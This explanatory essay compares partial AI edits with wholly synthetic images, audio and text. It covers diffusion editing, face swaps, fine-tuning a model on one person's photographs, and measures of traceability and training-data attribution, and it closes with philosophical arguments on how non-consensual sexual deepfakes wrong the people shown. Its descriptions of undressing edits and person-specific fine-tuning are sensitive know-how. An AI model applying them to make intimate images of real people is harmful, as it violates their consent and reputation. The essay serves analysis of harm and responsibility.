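# Partial edits and wholly synthetic outputs: how the difference bears on harm and responsibility

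## How AI edits real material and how it generates new material

A user can give a generative AI system an existing photograph, recording or passage and ask for a changed version, or describe something in words and receive images, sound, video or text that copy no particular original. Many laws, platform rules and built-in safeguards treat these two uses differently. For example, safeguards may stop an image model from undressing the woman in an uploaded photograph but allow it to draw a nude figure who does not exist. The question is whether the harm an output does, and the responsibility for it, really depend on how far the output can be traced back to a real person or source. A badly drawn rule could leave a woman unprotected because nobody altered an actual photograph of her, or it could treat an image that depicts no real person as an offence against one.

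*Source material* is the photograph, recording or text that a user gives the tool to work on. A *partial edit* keeps some of the source material and changes the rest. A *regenerated edit* also starts from source material, but the tool produces every pixel or audio sample anew, even where the result looks unchanged. A *wholly synthetic output* comes from a request that includes no source material. *Traceability* is the degree to which features of an output depend causally on a real person or source, and there are several ways to measure it. *Likeness* means the features by which others recognise a particular person, such as face, body or voice. An *identifiable person* is a real person whom viewers can recognise in an output, from likeness or from context such as a caption.

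A photograph and a generated picture are made differently, even when they look alike. A digital camera's sensor converts light from the subject into an electronic signal, which the camera turns into an image file. Hausken (2024) concludes in *Photorealism versus photography* that this process lets a photograph serve for detection as well as depiction, because a viewer can examine it for what the camera recorded. The generated pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that spread in spring 2023 only depict a scene, which no camera recorded. They imitate the style of photography, which Hausken calls photorealism. An edited photograph can contain both recorded and generated content, often with no visible boundary between them.

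### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators use a method called diffusion, or a close relative of it. Training starts with real images and ruins them. The program adds a little random noise to an image, then a little more, until nothing of the original remains. The image after t steps is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is random noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A neural network receives the noisy image x_t and the step number t, and has to predict ε. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that the program really added. After a very large number of such exercises the network can estimate, for any noisy picture, which part of it is noise.

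Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with pure noise, the network estimates the noise in it, the program removes a little, and the cycle repeats. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with broad structure appearing before detail. The network also receives the prompt. Because the training images had captions, it has learned which pictures go with which words, and at each step its estimate leans towards a picture that fits the text. The same prompt gives a different picture if the starting noise is different. The finished image's general look comes from a huge number of training images, and usually not from any particular one.

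A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so working on pixels directly takes a lot of computation. Most systems therefore use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent space) and expand it again. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a typical compression of eight times along each side, which cuts the generator's work by a factor of 64. The generator works only in the latent space, and the autoencoder's second half, the decoder, produces every pixel at the end. Many newer models also use flow matching in place of classic diffusion. The network learns the direction of a straight path from noise to image, and needs fewer steps to produce the image. Some systems instead predict an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, or combine this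 method with diffusion or flow matching.

### How the same model edits

The oldest way to edit a photograph with a diffusion model is inpainting, in which the user masks a region and the model generates new content for it. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can do this without being trained for the task. At every step of noise removal, the method combines the real photograph outside the mask, with as much noise added as that step requires, with whatever the model has produced so far inside the mask. At the last step it adds no noise to the area outside the mask, so the photograph's original content returns there.

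In Lugmayr and colleagues' first results, the generated regions matched the texture of the picture but didn't make sense as part of it. For example, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but formed no sensible part of the animal. They fixed this by repeatedly adding noise back and removing it again, which let the model fit the new region to its surroundings over several passes. The new part therefore depends on the photograph too, although it contains none of its pixels, because the surroundings determine what will look right in the gap.

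With a latent-space model, the result also depends on how the editing software uses the model's output. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of doctored images for testing forensic software, gives an example in which a user selects part of a photograph of a man and asks for skis. The model returns a complete new image that includes the skis. The software can splice only the selected region into the original, which leaves every other pixel unchanged, or it can deliver the complete new image. The two versions look alike at normal size, but enlarging the second shows small differences far from the skis, in the man's teeth, sunglasses and beard. In the terms above, the spliced version is a partial edit and the other is a regenerated edit, though the user's request was the same.

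*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) edits a picture without a mask. It adds a chosen amount of noise to the whole picture, then has the model remove it. The amount ranges from 0, where the program returns the supplied picture, to 1, where the noise has erased the picture and the model produces a random new image. Meng and colleagues found that settings between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for turning rough paintings into realistic scenes. Nothing in the mathematics marks a point in this range where editing stops and generation begins, so anyone who wants a boundary has to choose one.

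Most current systems take a more direct route and give the model the photograph along with the prompt. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which learns the probability p(x | y, c) of an output image x, given a context image y and an instruction c. If the user supplies a picture, the network edits it or places its subject in a new scene. If y is empty, the network uses the same weights to generate a picture from text alone. One demonstration starts with a photograph of a woman whose face is partly covered by an object. Successive instructions remove the object, place her in a street in Freiburg, and cover the street in snow, while her appearance, pose and clothes stay consistent. Each time, the model starts from noise and uses the photograph to guide the removal of that noise, without copying any of the photograph's pixels into the result.

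This merger of editing and generation is recent. According to Wu and colleagues, editing was still almost always a separate project with its own network in 2024, but six of the ten public technical reports they compared from 2025 and 2026 describe a single network for both. A rule that covers "editing tools" but not "image generators" would now be hard to apply, because the same network is often both.

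Regeneration also changes things that nobody asked to change. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) note that full regeneration is often the default in chat-based tools, and that its side effects include altered lighting, a cartoon-like look and changes to a person's identity. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors build up by compressing and expanding 179 images 25 times without editing them. With the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, fidelity fell by 12.48 decibels between the fifth cycle and the twenty-fifth, a roughly eighteenfold growth in squared error. When they rebuilt the autoencoder so that its compressing half exactly undoes its expanding half, the loss over the same cycles shrank to 0.57 decibels. The editing model also adds drift, even when instructed to keep the image unchanged.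 They reduce this drift with a separate correction, which uses the fact that intended edits tend to be strong and local while drift is weak and spread over the whole picture. After fifty rounds of editing with instructions to change nothing, either remedy alone left the image almost as degraded as the ordinary system did, but the two together kept it nearly intact. The drift is therefore a property of present tools and may shrink.

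Face-swapping software finds the face in a target picture, or in each frame of a video, and replaces it with a face that has another person's features, fitted to the target's pose and lighting. The output keeps the target's body and surroundings but shows the other person's face. *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test collection of manipulated videos, classes face swaps as partial fakes, together with removed objects and altered frames. It classes as "full" any video that a model generates from text, a still image or both. Many of its full fakes start from the first frame of a real video, so a clip can count as full and still show a real person in a real place. In this report, such a clip is a regenerated edit. Results that a study reports for "fully synthetic" material may therefore include clips that this report counts as edits.

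### Teaching a model one person's appearance

A model can also produce an image of a particular person when the prompt includes no picture. If the person is famous, the training data probably contained many captioned photographs of them, and the name alone may be enough. For anyone else, someone can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a few pictures of that person.

*DreamBooth* (2022) introduced a widely used version and demonstrated it on animals and objects, using three to five images of each subject. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the method ties the subject to a rare identifier word placed before an ordinary noun such as "cat". The model is trained to reproduce the subject's pictures when the prompt contains the identifier and to keep producing varied cats when it doesn't. To prevent the model from overfitting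 to the few pictures and losing that variety, the training also includes images of cats in general that the model itself generated. Afterwards the identifier works like any other word in a prompt, and the model can depict the subject in scenes where it was never photographed.

With fine-tuning, often one person collects the photographs and trains the model, and a stranger later downloads it and types a prompt. The stranger's output is wholly synthetic by the definition above because the request supplied no source material, but the likeness comes from specific photographs of a specific person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people, all publicly downloadable from two popular repositories. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual intimate images, which the repositories'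 terms prohibit. The number of images people have made with these models is unknown, and a single model can produce any number.

### Sound and text

The same divisions exist outside images. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that leading audio and video generators are now also built on the method of adding noise and learning to remove it. An audio editor can replace one word in a recorded sentence by generating a short stretch of speech that fits the voice and room sound on either side, and splicing it in. This is a partial edit, the audio equivalent of inpainting part of an image.

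Voice cloning is similar to generating an image from a reference photograph. The system derives a numerical description of a speaker's voice from a sample recording, then uses it to generate speech in a similar voice from a written script. The output need not contain any of the sample. Developers can also fine-tune a speech model on many recordings of one speaker, so that users don't need to provide a sample. A synthetic voice that imitates nobody is similar to an invented face.

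Text fits the scheme less neatly. A language model writes by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, each based on everything before it, including any text the user pasted in. When asked to polish a paragraph, it writes the whole paragraph again, so the result is technically a regenerated edit, even if nine sentences out of ten are unchanged. But a rewritten word is identical to the original, whereas a repainted tooth differs slightly from the photographed one. The test for a quotation is therefore whether its wording and meaning match what the person said, not whether the model regenerated the words.

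### The six cases

Six example images will serve to test each rule and theory.

1. A user brightens a real photograph.
2. A user alters a clothed photograph of a real woman so that she appears nude. Her face stays untouched.
3. A user supplies a photograph of the woman, and the tool generates a new picture of her from it, keeping no original pixel.
4. A user supplies no photograph and still obtains a picture of her, because the model responds to her name or because somebody fine-tuned it on her pictures.
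5. A picture shows an invented woman who by chance resembles a real one.
6. A picture shows an invented woman who resembles nobody.

Case 1 is included to test whether a rule covers too much. The share of changed pixels is a poor guide to what matters. Ordinary brightening changes the value of nearly every pixel but leaves the content as it was, while the edit in case 2 may change less than half of the picture and do grave harm. The share also depends on the software. If the user in case 1 asks a chat-based tool to brighten the photograph, the tool may regenerate the whole image, and the result then technically belongs with case 3.

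The sexual versions of cases 3 to 6 are the hard ones. In case 2, somebody altered a photograph of the woman, and her own face is still in the picture. A sexual version of case 3 can look the same to everyone who sees it, and which case an image belongs to may depend on a splicing step that the user never noticed. A law against altering photographs might cover the case 2 image but not the case 3 image. In case 4, the person who typed the request may never have had a photograph of her, and whoever trained the model may never have seen the resulting image. In case 5, nobody used her pictures or had her in mind, but her colleagues may still recognise her. Case 6 depicts no real person, so an objection to it cannot rest on a wrong to the woman shown.

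## What it means for an output to be traceable to a real source

People may call an image traceable to a real source because it keeps part of a photograph, because its features depend on how someone looked, because its face matches a real person's, or because the model learned from that person's pictures. Each property has its own measure, and an image can score high on one and zero on another.

### The share of the source that remains

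The simplest measure is a count. If the source photograph x and the output y both have N pixels, the kept share is

K = (number of pixels where y equals x) / N

If someone replaces 40,000 pixels in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the other 960,000 stay the same, so the kept share, K, is 0.96. The replaced area could be a square 200 pixels wide, big enough to hold the words on a protester's placard. Changing those words can make the protester appear to support what she came to oppose. For text, K is the share of words kept. If an editor deletes "not" from "I will not raise taxes" in a 200-word speech, K is 99.5%, but the promise is reversed.

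A low share is no better as a sign of harm, as the brightened photograph in case 1 shows. Ignoring small differences would handle slight brightening, but not a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, because almost every position would hold a new value.

Measuring the size of the changes as well as their number doesn't help much either. The usual measure is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) edited two copies of a picture. They added a pistol to one and made a barely noticeable change to the brightness around a hand in the other. By this measure, both copies differed from the original by exactly the same amount, 1.83. Meding and Sorge conclude that the extent of a change in the data is a poor measure of its impact, and they criticise an exemption for minor edits in the EU AI Act on that ground.

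### Dependence on the source

A photograph of a frowning woman would have looked different if she had been smiling. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, and it is central to Walton's (1984) account of photography in *Transparent Pictures*. Walton held that photographs are transparent, so that when we look at old family photographs "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". *Photographs Are Not Transparent* rejects that conclusion but sets out the reasoning behind it, which is that a photograph's features depend on the scene in a way that doesn't pass through anybody's beliefs or intentions. A realistic painting may also depend on its subject, but only through what the painter noticed and chose to paint.

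Cavedon-Taylor (2021) illustrates the difference with a photographer and a painter who are both hallucinating. The photographer's picture still shows what was in front of the camera, while the painter's shows the hallucination. This is why Leland Stanford went to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge, and not to a painter, to find out whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves in the air.

Tracing an output to a real source requires only that the output depend on that source, whether or not viewers literally see the source through it. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton takes up an objection from the critic Edwin Martin, who pointed out that footprints are caused just as mechanically as photographs, yet nobody sees a foot through a footprint. The footprint can still be traced to the foot because the foot made it.

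To turn the idea into a measure, let y′ be the output that the same process would have produced if the source had differed in some respect. For a feature f of the output, such as hair length,

D_f = 1 if f(y′) differs from f(y), and 0 if it does not

Anyone with access to the generator can test how much an output depends on the supplied photograph. They keep the prompt and the starting noise the same, change the woman's hair in the photograph, and check whether her hair changes in the output. Repeating this for a list of features and averaging the results gives a dependence score D between 0 and 1. With SDEdit, D should fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the amount of added noise rises.

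Whether a picture is a photograph doesn't settle how much it depends on its source. The philosopher Catharine Abell notes that a careful drawing of a mountain can depend on the mountain's shape, while a drawing made from a stock formula for mountains need not, and that painting over a photograph can cut its dependence on the scene. Similarly, in case 2, the undressed photograph, the woman's face in the output depends on her real face. The nude body depends mostly on the pictures that trained the model and on the pose and skin tone it has to fit, so it won't show a scar she has under her clothes.

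The score D varies with the list of features, so a person who counts many background details will get a different score from one who counts only the face. D can also be high even when nobody is recognisable, as in a photograph of a stranger's back.

### Whether an unedited original exists

Measuring how much of an original survives in an edited photo requires an untouched original, and a phone doesn't provide one. Meding and Sorge explain that each point on a typical camera sensor records only one of the three colours red, green and blue. Software estimates the other two, so two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. The software also fills in for faulty sensor points, removes noise, corrects lens distortion and dark corners, adjusts colours for the lighting and sharpens edges. Professional photographers often keep the raw sensor data, but even a raw file needs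 processing before anyone can view it.

These routine corrections mostly preserve dependence on the scene, and some strengthen it by removing noise, which carries no information about the subject. Two newer phone features are harder to classify. In March 2023 a Reddit user photographed an image of the moon on a computer screen and showed that some Samsung phones, on recognising the moon, add lunar texture that the camera could not have captured. Samsung confirmed within days that it used deep learning on moon pictures. Meding and Sorge regard an ordinary moon shot of this kind as authentic, because the moon was there and its face doesn't change. The fine detail fails the dependence test, though, because it comes from the software's training and would look the same if a new crater had appeared that evening.

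Google's Best Take feature combines each person's best face from a burst of group photographs, taken within about ten seconds, into one picture. Each face comes from a real photograph, but the scene as a whole never took place. Meding and Sorge point out that ten seconds is long enough for a mood to change. Somebody may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at their expense, and the finished picture would show that person smiling along.

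The share of material that an edit keeps is meaningful only relative to a specific file, such as the first one the camera saved. On some phones, that file already contains material from other moments or from a model, so editing has no neutral starting point. Whichever file counts as the original, we can still test whether each feature of the output depends on the source.

### Likeness

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training pushes the lists for different pictures of one person towards the same direction, and the lists for different people apart. The usual measure of how closely two lists u and v agree is their cosine similarity,

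cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A score of 1 means the same direction. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. The software declares a match when the score reaches a threshold that its operator has chosen.

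A low matching threshold catches more distorted pictures of the right woman, but it also wrongly matches more strangers. If, for illustration, a threshold wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 100,000, a face that a model invented would match about 100 women in a population of ten million. We should expect chance resemblances like the one in case 5 whenever the population is large enough.

A high score is evidence only that faces resemble each other, not of where a face came from. The score also covers only the face, so a tattoo, a distinctive body or a caption with a name may identify a woman whose face scores far below the threshold. Whether resemblance alone can wrong a person is a separate question.

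### The influence of training pictures

In case 4 the user supplies no photograph, and the woman's appearance comes from what the model learned. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y from a given prompt, and p₋z(y) the probability after training without the example z. The influence of z on y is

I_z(y) = 1 − p₋z(y) / p(y)

A value of 0 means removing the example makes no difference, and a value near 1 means the model would almost never have produced this output without it. A negative value means the example made the output less likely.

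Nobody can calculate this for every example in a large training set, because each one would require a new training run. The probability of one exact image is also hard to work out. Researchers on training-data attribution, the attempt to find which examples lie behind an output, therefore use substitutes. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, start from a comparison of two models, F trained on everything and F₋z trained without z. They add noise to the finished picture, let both models estimate how to remove it, and compare the estimates:

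τ_z(y) = average of w · |F(noisy y) − F₋z(noisy y)|²

The average covers many amounts and patterns of noise, with a weight w that depends on the amount. Training F₋z for every z would take too much compute, so the method estimates the difference from gradients. A picture's gradient measures how the model's output for that picture responds to small changes in each of the model's weights. A training picture scores high if its gradient lines up with the generated picture's, after a correction for how strongly the whole training set constrains each weight. Influence functions, an older family of methods, work in much the same way but use gradients of the training error.

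Other methods make the model unlearn the output and then check which training pictures it has become worse at reconstructing. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues improved on this approach in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026). They acknowledge that the approach doesn't establish that the affected pictures caused the output, although earlier experiments found a significant correlation.

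The standard check on all these methods is to remove the pictures they pick and retrain the model. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, did this for 110 generated images and a training set of about 100,000 captioned photographs. Removing the 500 photographs that their best method ranked highest raised the retrained model's error on the generated image by 0.00583, compared with 0.00351 for 500 random photographs. The method finds pictures that matter, but removing random ones produces about three-fifths of the same rise.

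Part of the reason may be that training twice on identical data can yield different models, because the initial weights and the grouping of examples are random, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They argue that a training example's influence should mean how it changes the whole range of outputs that repeated training would give. Retraining a model once without a photograph isn't enough to separate the effect of removing it from this random variation.

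### What attribution can establish about one output

Retraining tests mostly concern groups of pictures. Serrà and colleagues removed the top 2% of the training set for each of 20 outputs, up to 40% in total. When they removed 40% at random instead, the retrained model still produced strikingly similar images from the same starting noise. In the same kind of test on captioned photographs, Liu and colleagues' most accurate method scored 0.783, meaning that a picture regenerated after targeted removal had changed more than one regenerated after random removal in about 78 of 100 comparisons. Guessing would give 50. This is good evidence that the selected group matters, but it doesn't show that any single picture in it does.

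In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) tested how removing a single source from the training data changes a model's outputs. Their model combined many component models, each trained on a different part of the data. They removed a source by switching off every component trained on it, so they could test thousands of removals without retraining. The largest change that any one removal made to an output shrank as the training set grew. If this trend continued to 100 million examples, the change would be too small to see. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed.

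They also found training images that closely resembled an output but made no visible difference to it when removed. If a woman finds her photograph in a training set and a generated picture resembles it, she hasn't yet shown that the photograph was needed to produce the picture.

A person's photographs can together account for a likeness even when each one has an influence near zero. If a model has learned an actress's face from a thousand photographs, removing any one of them would not stop it from drawing her. Tracing an output to a person therefore requires removing all of that person's pictures at once. Dai and Gifford did treat each celebrity as a single source in some runs, but those models generated faces from noise alone. A name in the prompt probably concentrates influence on the pictures labeled with that name.

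A model fine-tuned on photographs of one woman is much easier to examine. The base model is already a version without those photographs, so an investigator who has both models can give them the same prompt and compare the outputs. If only the fine-tuned model draws her, the added photographs are the reason.

For large general models the evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues could not feasibly retrain Stable Diffusion, so they tested their fast method against the rankings of a slower one. A good result means only that the two methods agree, and both could be wrong. On the smaller model, the fast method takes about 19 milliseconds and the slow one over two hours, but the fast method only ranks pictures and doesn't show how much influence each one had. Some picture always comes first, even if its influence is negligible. Different methods also pick different pictures. Serrà and colleagues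 found that almost no method shared more than 35% of its top choices with any other.

A single ranking of training pictures may also be the wrong kind of answer, because different pictures can influence the subject, style and background of an output. For a generated watercolour of the Pokémon character Eevee in a bamboo forest, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrieves a separate set of training pictures for each. A depicted person will usually care only about the subject. She will rarely have access to the model, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes effective attribution without such access as an open challenge. It proposes comparing small patches of images directly.

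Language models allow a stricter check, because researchers can search the training text for a given fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They then used three influence methods to look for the sentences from which the full model had learned that fact. At most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both parts. With one of the methods, on a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top results mentioned only one part, such as Paris alone. The methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% on one. Sentences that mention only one part can still help a model learn a fact, so these results aren't simply errors, but they would be poor evidence that a particular document was the source of a statement.

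Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame", and Liu and colleagues state that attribution scores alone do not establish copying. A high score for a single output from a large model is a reason to look further. Proving that a photograph was copied would require other evidence, such as both a near-exact match and a record that the photograph was in the training data.

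### Tracing to a person and tracing to a work

An output made from a photograph of a person can be traceable to the person shown, to the photographer's work, or to both. If an editor removes the only person from a landscape photograph, the result is still traceable to the photographer's work but not to anyone's likeness. If a model uses a portrait to put its sitter in a new scene, pose and light, the result may show her clearly but retain almost nothing of what the photographer contributed.

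*Dutch court artist compensated over AI-manipulated sketches* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Noord-Brabant branch of the Dutch Party for Freedom used AI to alter a drawing by the court artist Petra Urban, then used the result in a video on Instagram and Facebook. The drawing showed two Syrian brothers who had gone to jail. Urban objected that nobody had asked permission, that a political party had used work she wants to keep neutral, and that AI had distorted it. Dutch law gives creators copyright and a right to object to derogatory changes that could damage their reputation. An MP for the party accepted responsibility, and Urban received compensation. The MP said he had believed that a manipulated image was no longer under copyright.

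That belief wrongly assumes that altering a picture cuts its link to the original. The claim was Urban's because the altered picture still used her drawing. The drawing depended on the brothers' faces only through how she saw and drew them, a kind of dependence that Walton contrasts with photography. Her claim did not require the brothers to be recognisable. In another Dutch case, the people shown were the ones wronged. According to Dutch News' *Forum voor Democratie MP loses appeal over Nazi flag tweet* (2026), an appeal court ordered the MP Pepijn van Houwelingen to pay a €450 fine for insulting two former ministers with a doctored photograph showing them with a Nazi flag. The offence would have been the same if he had taken the original photograph himself.

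The measures differ in the same way, since the kept share concerns a work and likeness concerns a person. Dependence can be on either, so the writer has to specify which. Training influence applies to a single picture, and it measures a person's contribution only when all the pictures of that person are counted together.

### The six cases scored

The table scores how traceable each of the six cases is to the woman, except for the kept share, which measures traceability to the supplied photograph of her. Case 1 is assumed to be a photograph of the same woman, and case 4 a model fine-tuned on five pictures of her. In the other cases, the training data contains no pictures of her. The likeness score compares each output with another real photograph of her, and a score of 0.50 or above counts as a match. The zeros follow from the descriptions of the cases, and all other numbers, including the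 threshold, are invented for illustration.

| Case | Kept share | Dependence | Likeness | Influence of one training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightened photograph | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2. Undressed photograph, face untouched | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3. New picture generated from her photograph | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4. Picture from a model fine-tuned on her | no source | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
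| 5. Invented woman who resembles her by chance | no source | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 6. Invented woman who resembles nobody | no source | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The undressed photograph has the highest kept share, while the harmless brightened one scores almost as low as a picture with no original pixels. Dependence is highest for the brightened photograph and zero for the chance lookalike. Likeness doesn't distinguish the brightened photograph from the undressed one, and the chance lookalike also counts as a match, scoring just below the fine-tuned model's picture. Only case 4 scores on training influence. A rule that required a kept share above one half would cover only case 2, while a rule based on a likeness match would cover the first five cases.

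Software can also change some scores more easily than others. If the editing tool in case 2 skipped the splicing step, the kept share would fall from 0.60 to nearly zero, while the other scores would hardly change. None of the four scores depends on whether a picture is sexual, so a clothed and a nude version of case 3 could have identical scores.

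## When an image is of a real person, and what wrongs that person

The four measures describe connections between an image and a woman. They leave open whether any of those connections gives her a complaint against whoever made the image. The case for classifying harms by traceability assumes that some do, and it has three premises:

1. An image wrongs the person it depicts only if its maker used something of hers.
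2. A maker uses something of hers only if a causal link runs from her to the image.
3. Edited photographs have such a link, and invented pictures do not.

If all three are true, edits can wrong the person shown, but wholly synthetic images cannot. Wronging someone here means violating a claim she has on others, and harming her means leaving her worse off, so a landslide can harm people without wronging them.

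Even then, the premises only give necessary conditions for a wrong. The brightened photograph in case 1 meets them but wrongs nobody, so a defender of the argument still has to explain why the undressed photograph in case 2 is different.

### Testing the premises

A false caption is a hard case for premise 1. Suppose somebody generates a nude picture of a woman who resembles nobody, as in case 6, and posts it under the name of a local teacher. The teacher's friends can see that it isn't her, but parents who have never met her may believe the caption. A defender of the premise can reply that the maker did use something of hers, her name. That seems right, but it means we can't tell from the picture alone whether anyone was wronged. The teacher would score close to zero on all four measures, so she wouldn't count as a victim under a rule based only on the picture.

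Premise 2 must account for the chance double in case 5. Her colleagues recognise her in a sexual picture, and she may suffer as much as if somebody had copied her face. The usual reply is that she was unlucky but nobody has wronged her. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the track doesn't depict him. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, infers from this example that resemblance alone may not be enough to make a person's consent necessary.

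The reply works only while the resemblance remains an accident. If a colleague finds the picture online and sends it round the office because it looks like her, he is using her likeness, even though the picture was made without any connection to her. Premise 2 is too narrow because it considers only how the image was made and ignores her connection to his decision to send it.

Someone can use a photograph of one identical twin to target the other. Benn imagines that one twin takes part in pornography and the other objects because people will think it is her. The first twin can answer that the camera never recorded her sister, and Benn finds both positions understandable. Now suppose a man makes a sexual picture from photographs of only one twin and sends it to the other twin's employer under the other twin's name. The picture depends on the photographed twin's face, and he wronged her by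 using her photographs without permission. He also wronged the other twin, although the picture can be traced to her only by likeness.

Premise 3 fails on case 4, where a wholly synthetic output has the causal link that, according to the premise, only edits have. The link can also run through somebody's memory. A man who knows a woman by sight could describe her to an image generator, compare the result with what he remembers, and revise the description until the picture is recognisably her. This would work even if the model had never been trained on a photograph of her.

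A defender could drop the contrast between edits and inventions and classify images by their causal link to a real person, but weak links are very common. Thousands of people in the training pictures contributed something to the invented woman in case 6, and Benn notes that if the chain from photograph to output never breaks, all of them might object to any pornography the model produces. She thinks the link is probably too weak when a single pixel of someone's photograph is used to set the skin colour of a figure in a sexual image, but she leaves the exact threshold open. Dai and Gifford found that removing one source often makes little difference to an output, which suggests that most people in a large training set fall below any sensible threshold.

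### Benn's two connections

Benn's own argument starts with a common objection to child pornography, that making it requires abusing a child. This objection seems to leave the child in an edited picture without a complaint, since making the picture may require no such abuse. Benn replies that the objection is too narrow even for ordinary photographs, because taking an indecent photograph of a naked child wrongs the child even if the photograph records no act of abuse.

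Whether an act is permissible and whether an image of it is permissible are separate questions. A witness may testify in a British court, but photographing the witness there is illegal. It is often permissible to photograph war crimes, even though the crimes themselves are wrong. A couple secretly filmed having sex in a holiday flat have agreed to the sex but not to the recording. Benn concludes that making a sexual image of people requires their consent to the image, whatever else they have agreed to. Children cannot give that consent, so such an image always wrongs them.

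Benn describes two ways an image can be "of us". One is identifiability, meaning that people can recognise us in it, and the other is a material connection, the physical link between a photograph and whatever stood in front of the camera. A photograph of a woman from the neck down, or one so blurred that she can't recognise herself, is still a photograph of her. Benn thinks her claim is stronger the more the image resembles her, but that she still has one when nobody can identify her. By this reasoning, a performer whose filmed body appears beneath a celebrity's face in a face swap also has a claim, even though viewers recognise only the celebrity.

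Editing a photograph doesn't remove its material connection to the person in it. Photographers were combining negatives by the 1850s, Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles, and some phone apps now apply a filter before the user takes the picture, so no unfiltered original exists. Nobody thinks that adding a filter to a pornographic photograph cancels the need for consent. Benn argues that no line between photographs and doctored images is sharp enough to justify requiring consent for one and not the other.

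The original photograph in case 2 was not sexual, however. Benn draws on the philosopher Michael Rea, who counts material as pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. Rea's example is a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe, which was not pornography in *Life* magazine but would have been in *Hustler*. Adding sexual content to a photograph changes its expected use just as moving it to *Hustler* would, so it requires new consent. Posting the original online does not provide that consent, because few people give informed agreement to a website's terms, and Benn doubts that anyone can waive the need for consent to sexual images in advance.

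The material connection is an awkward basis for requiring consent, because people other than the sitter can have it too. A photographer is as much a cause of a photograph as the sitter is. Benn also considers a case where someone leaves a handprint in wet paint on a fence and another person uses the print in a pornographic picture. She doesn't settle whether such links can require consent, and limits her claim to what a photograph captures of the person in front of the camera.

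Her account covers case 3 as well as case 2, because the new picture is recognisable and comes from a photograph of the woman. She is less definite about pictures that aren't made from a photograph. In a note she leaves open whether an intention to depict someone can replace the material connection, but in her conclusion she writes that her argument can explain objections to purely synthetic pornography meant to make a particular person identifiable. This question doesn't affect the case of the model fine-tuned on a woman's pictures, since those pictures provide the connection, but it does affect the case of the picture made from a man's memory. If a photograph were required, the man could avoid needing the woman's consent by describing her well.

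### Falsehood, reputation and women as a group

De Ruiter (2021), by contrast, argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that the most distinctive wrong is using digital data about people's faces or voices to portray them in ways they would object to, though whether the fake deceives viewers and what its maker intended also matter. Face and voice are central to how others identify us, so de Ruiter thinks people have a right to influence realistic portrayals of themselves. On this view, a woman who would object to a sexual picture has the same complaint in cases 2, 3 and 4. The argument doesn't cover digitally produced faces of people who don't exist, and it doesn't seem to cover the chance double either, because nobody used her data.

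Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, imagines an accurate fake of a pornographic actor who has willingly filmed and published a scene. Somebody films a body double repeating the scene frame by frame, then swaps in the actor's face. Everything the result shows about the actor is true and already public, but Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor. He compares it to a man who is owed £50 and forges his debtor's signature on a cheque for that amount. The amount is right, but the debtor never authorised the payment. De Ruiter's view covers the actor only if being "unwilling to be portrayed" includes objecting to how the picture was made as well as to what it shows.

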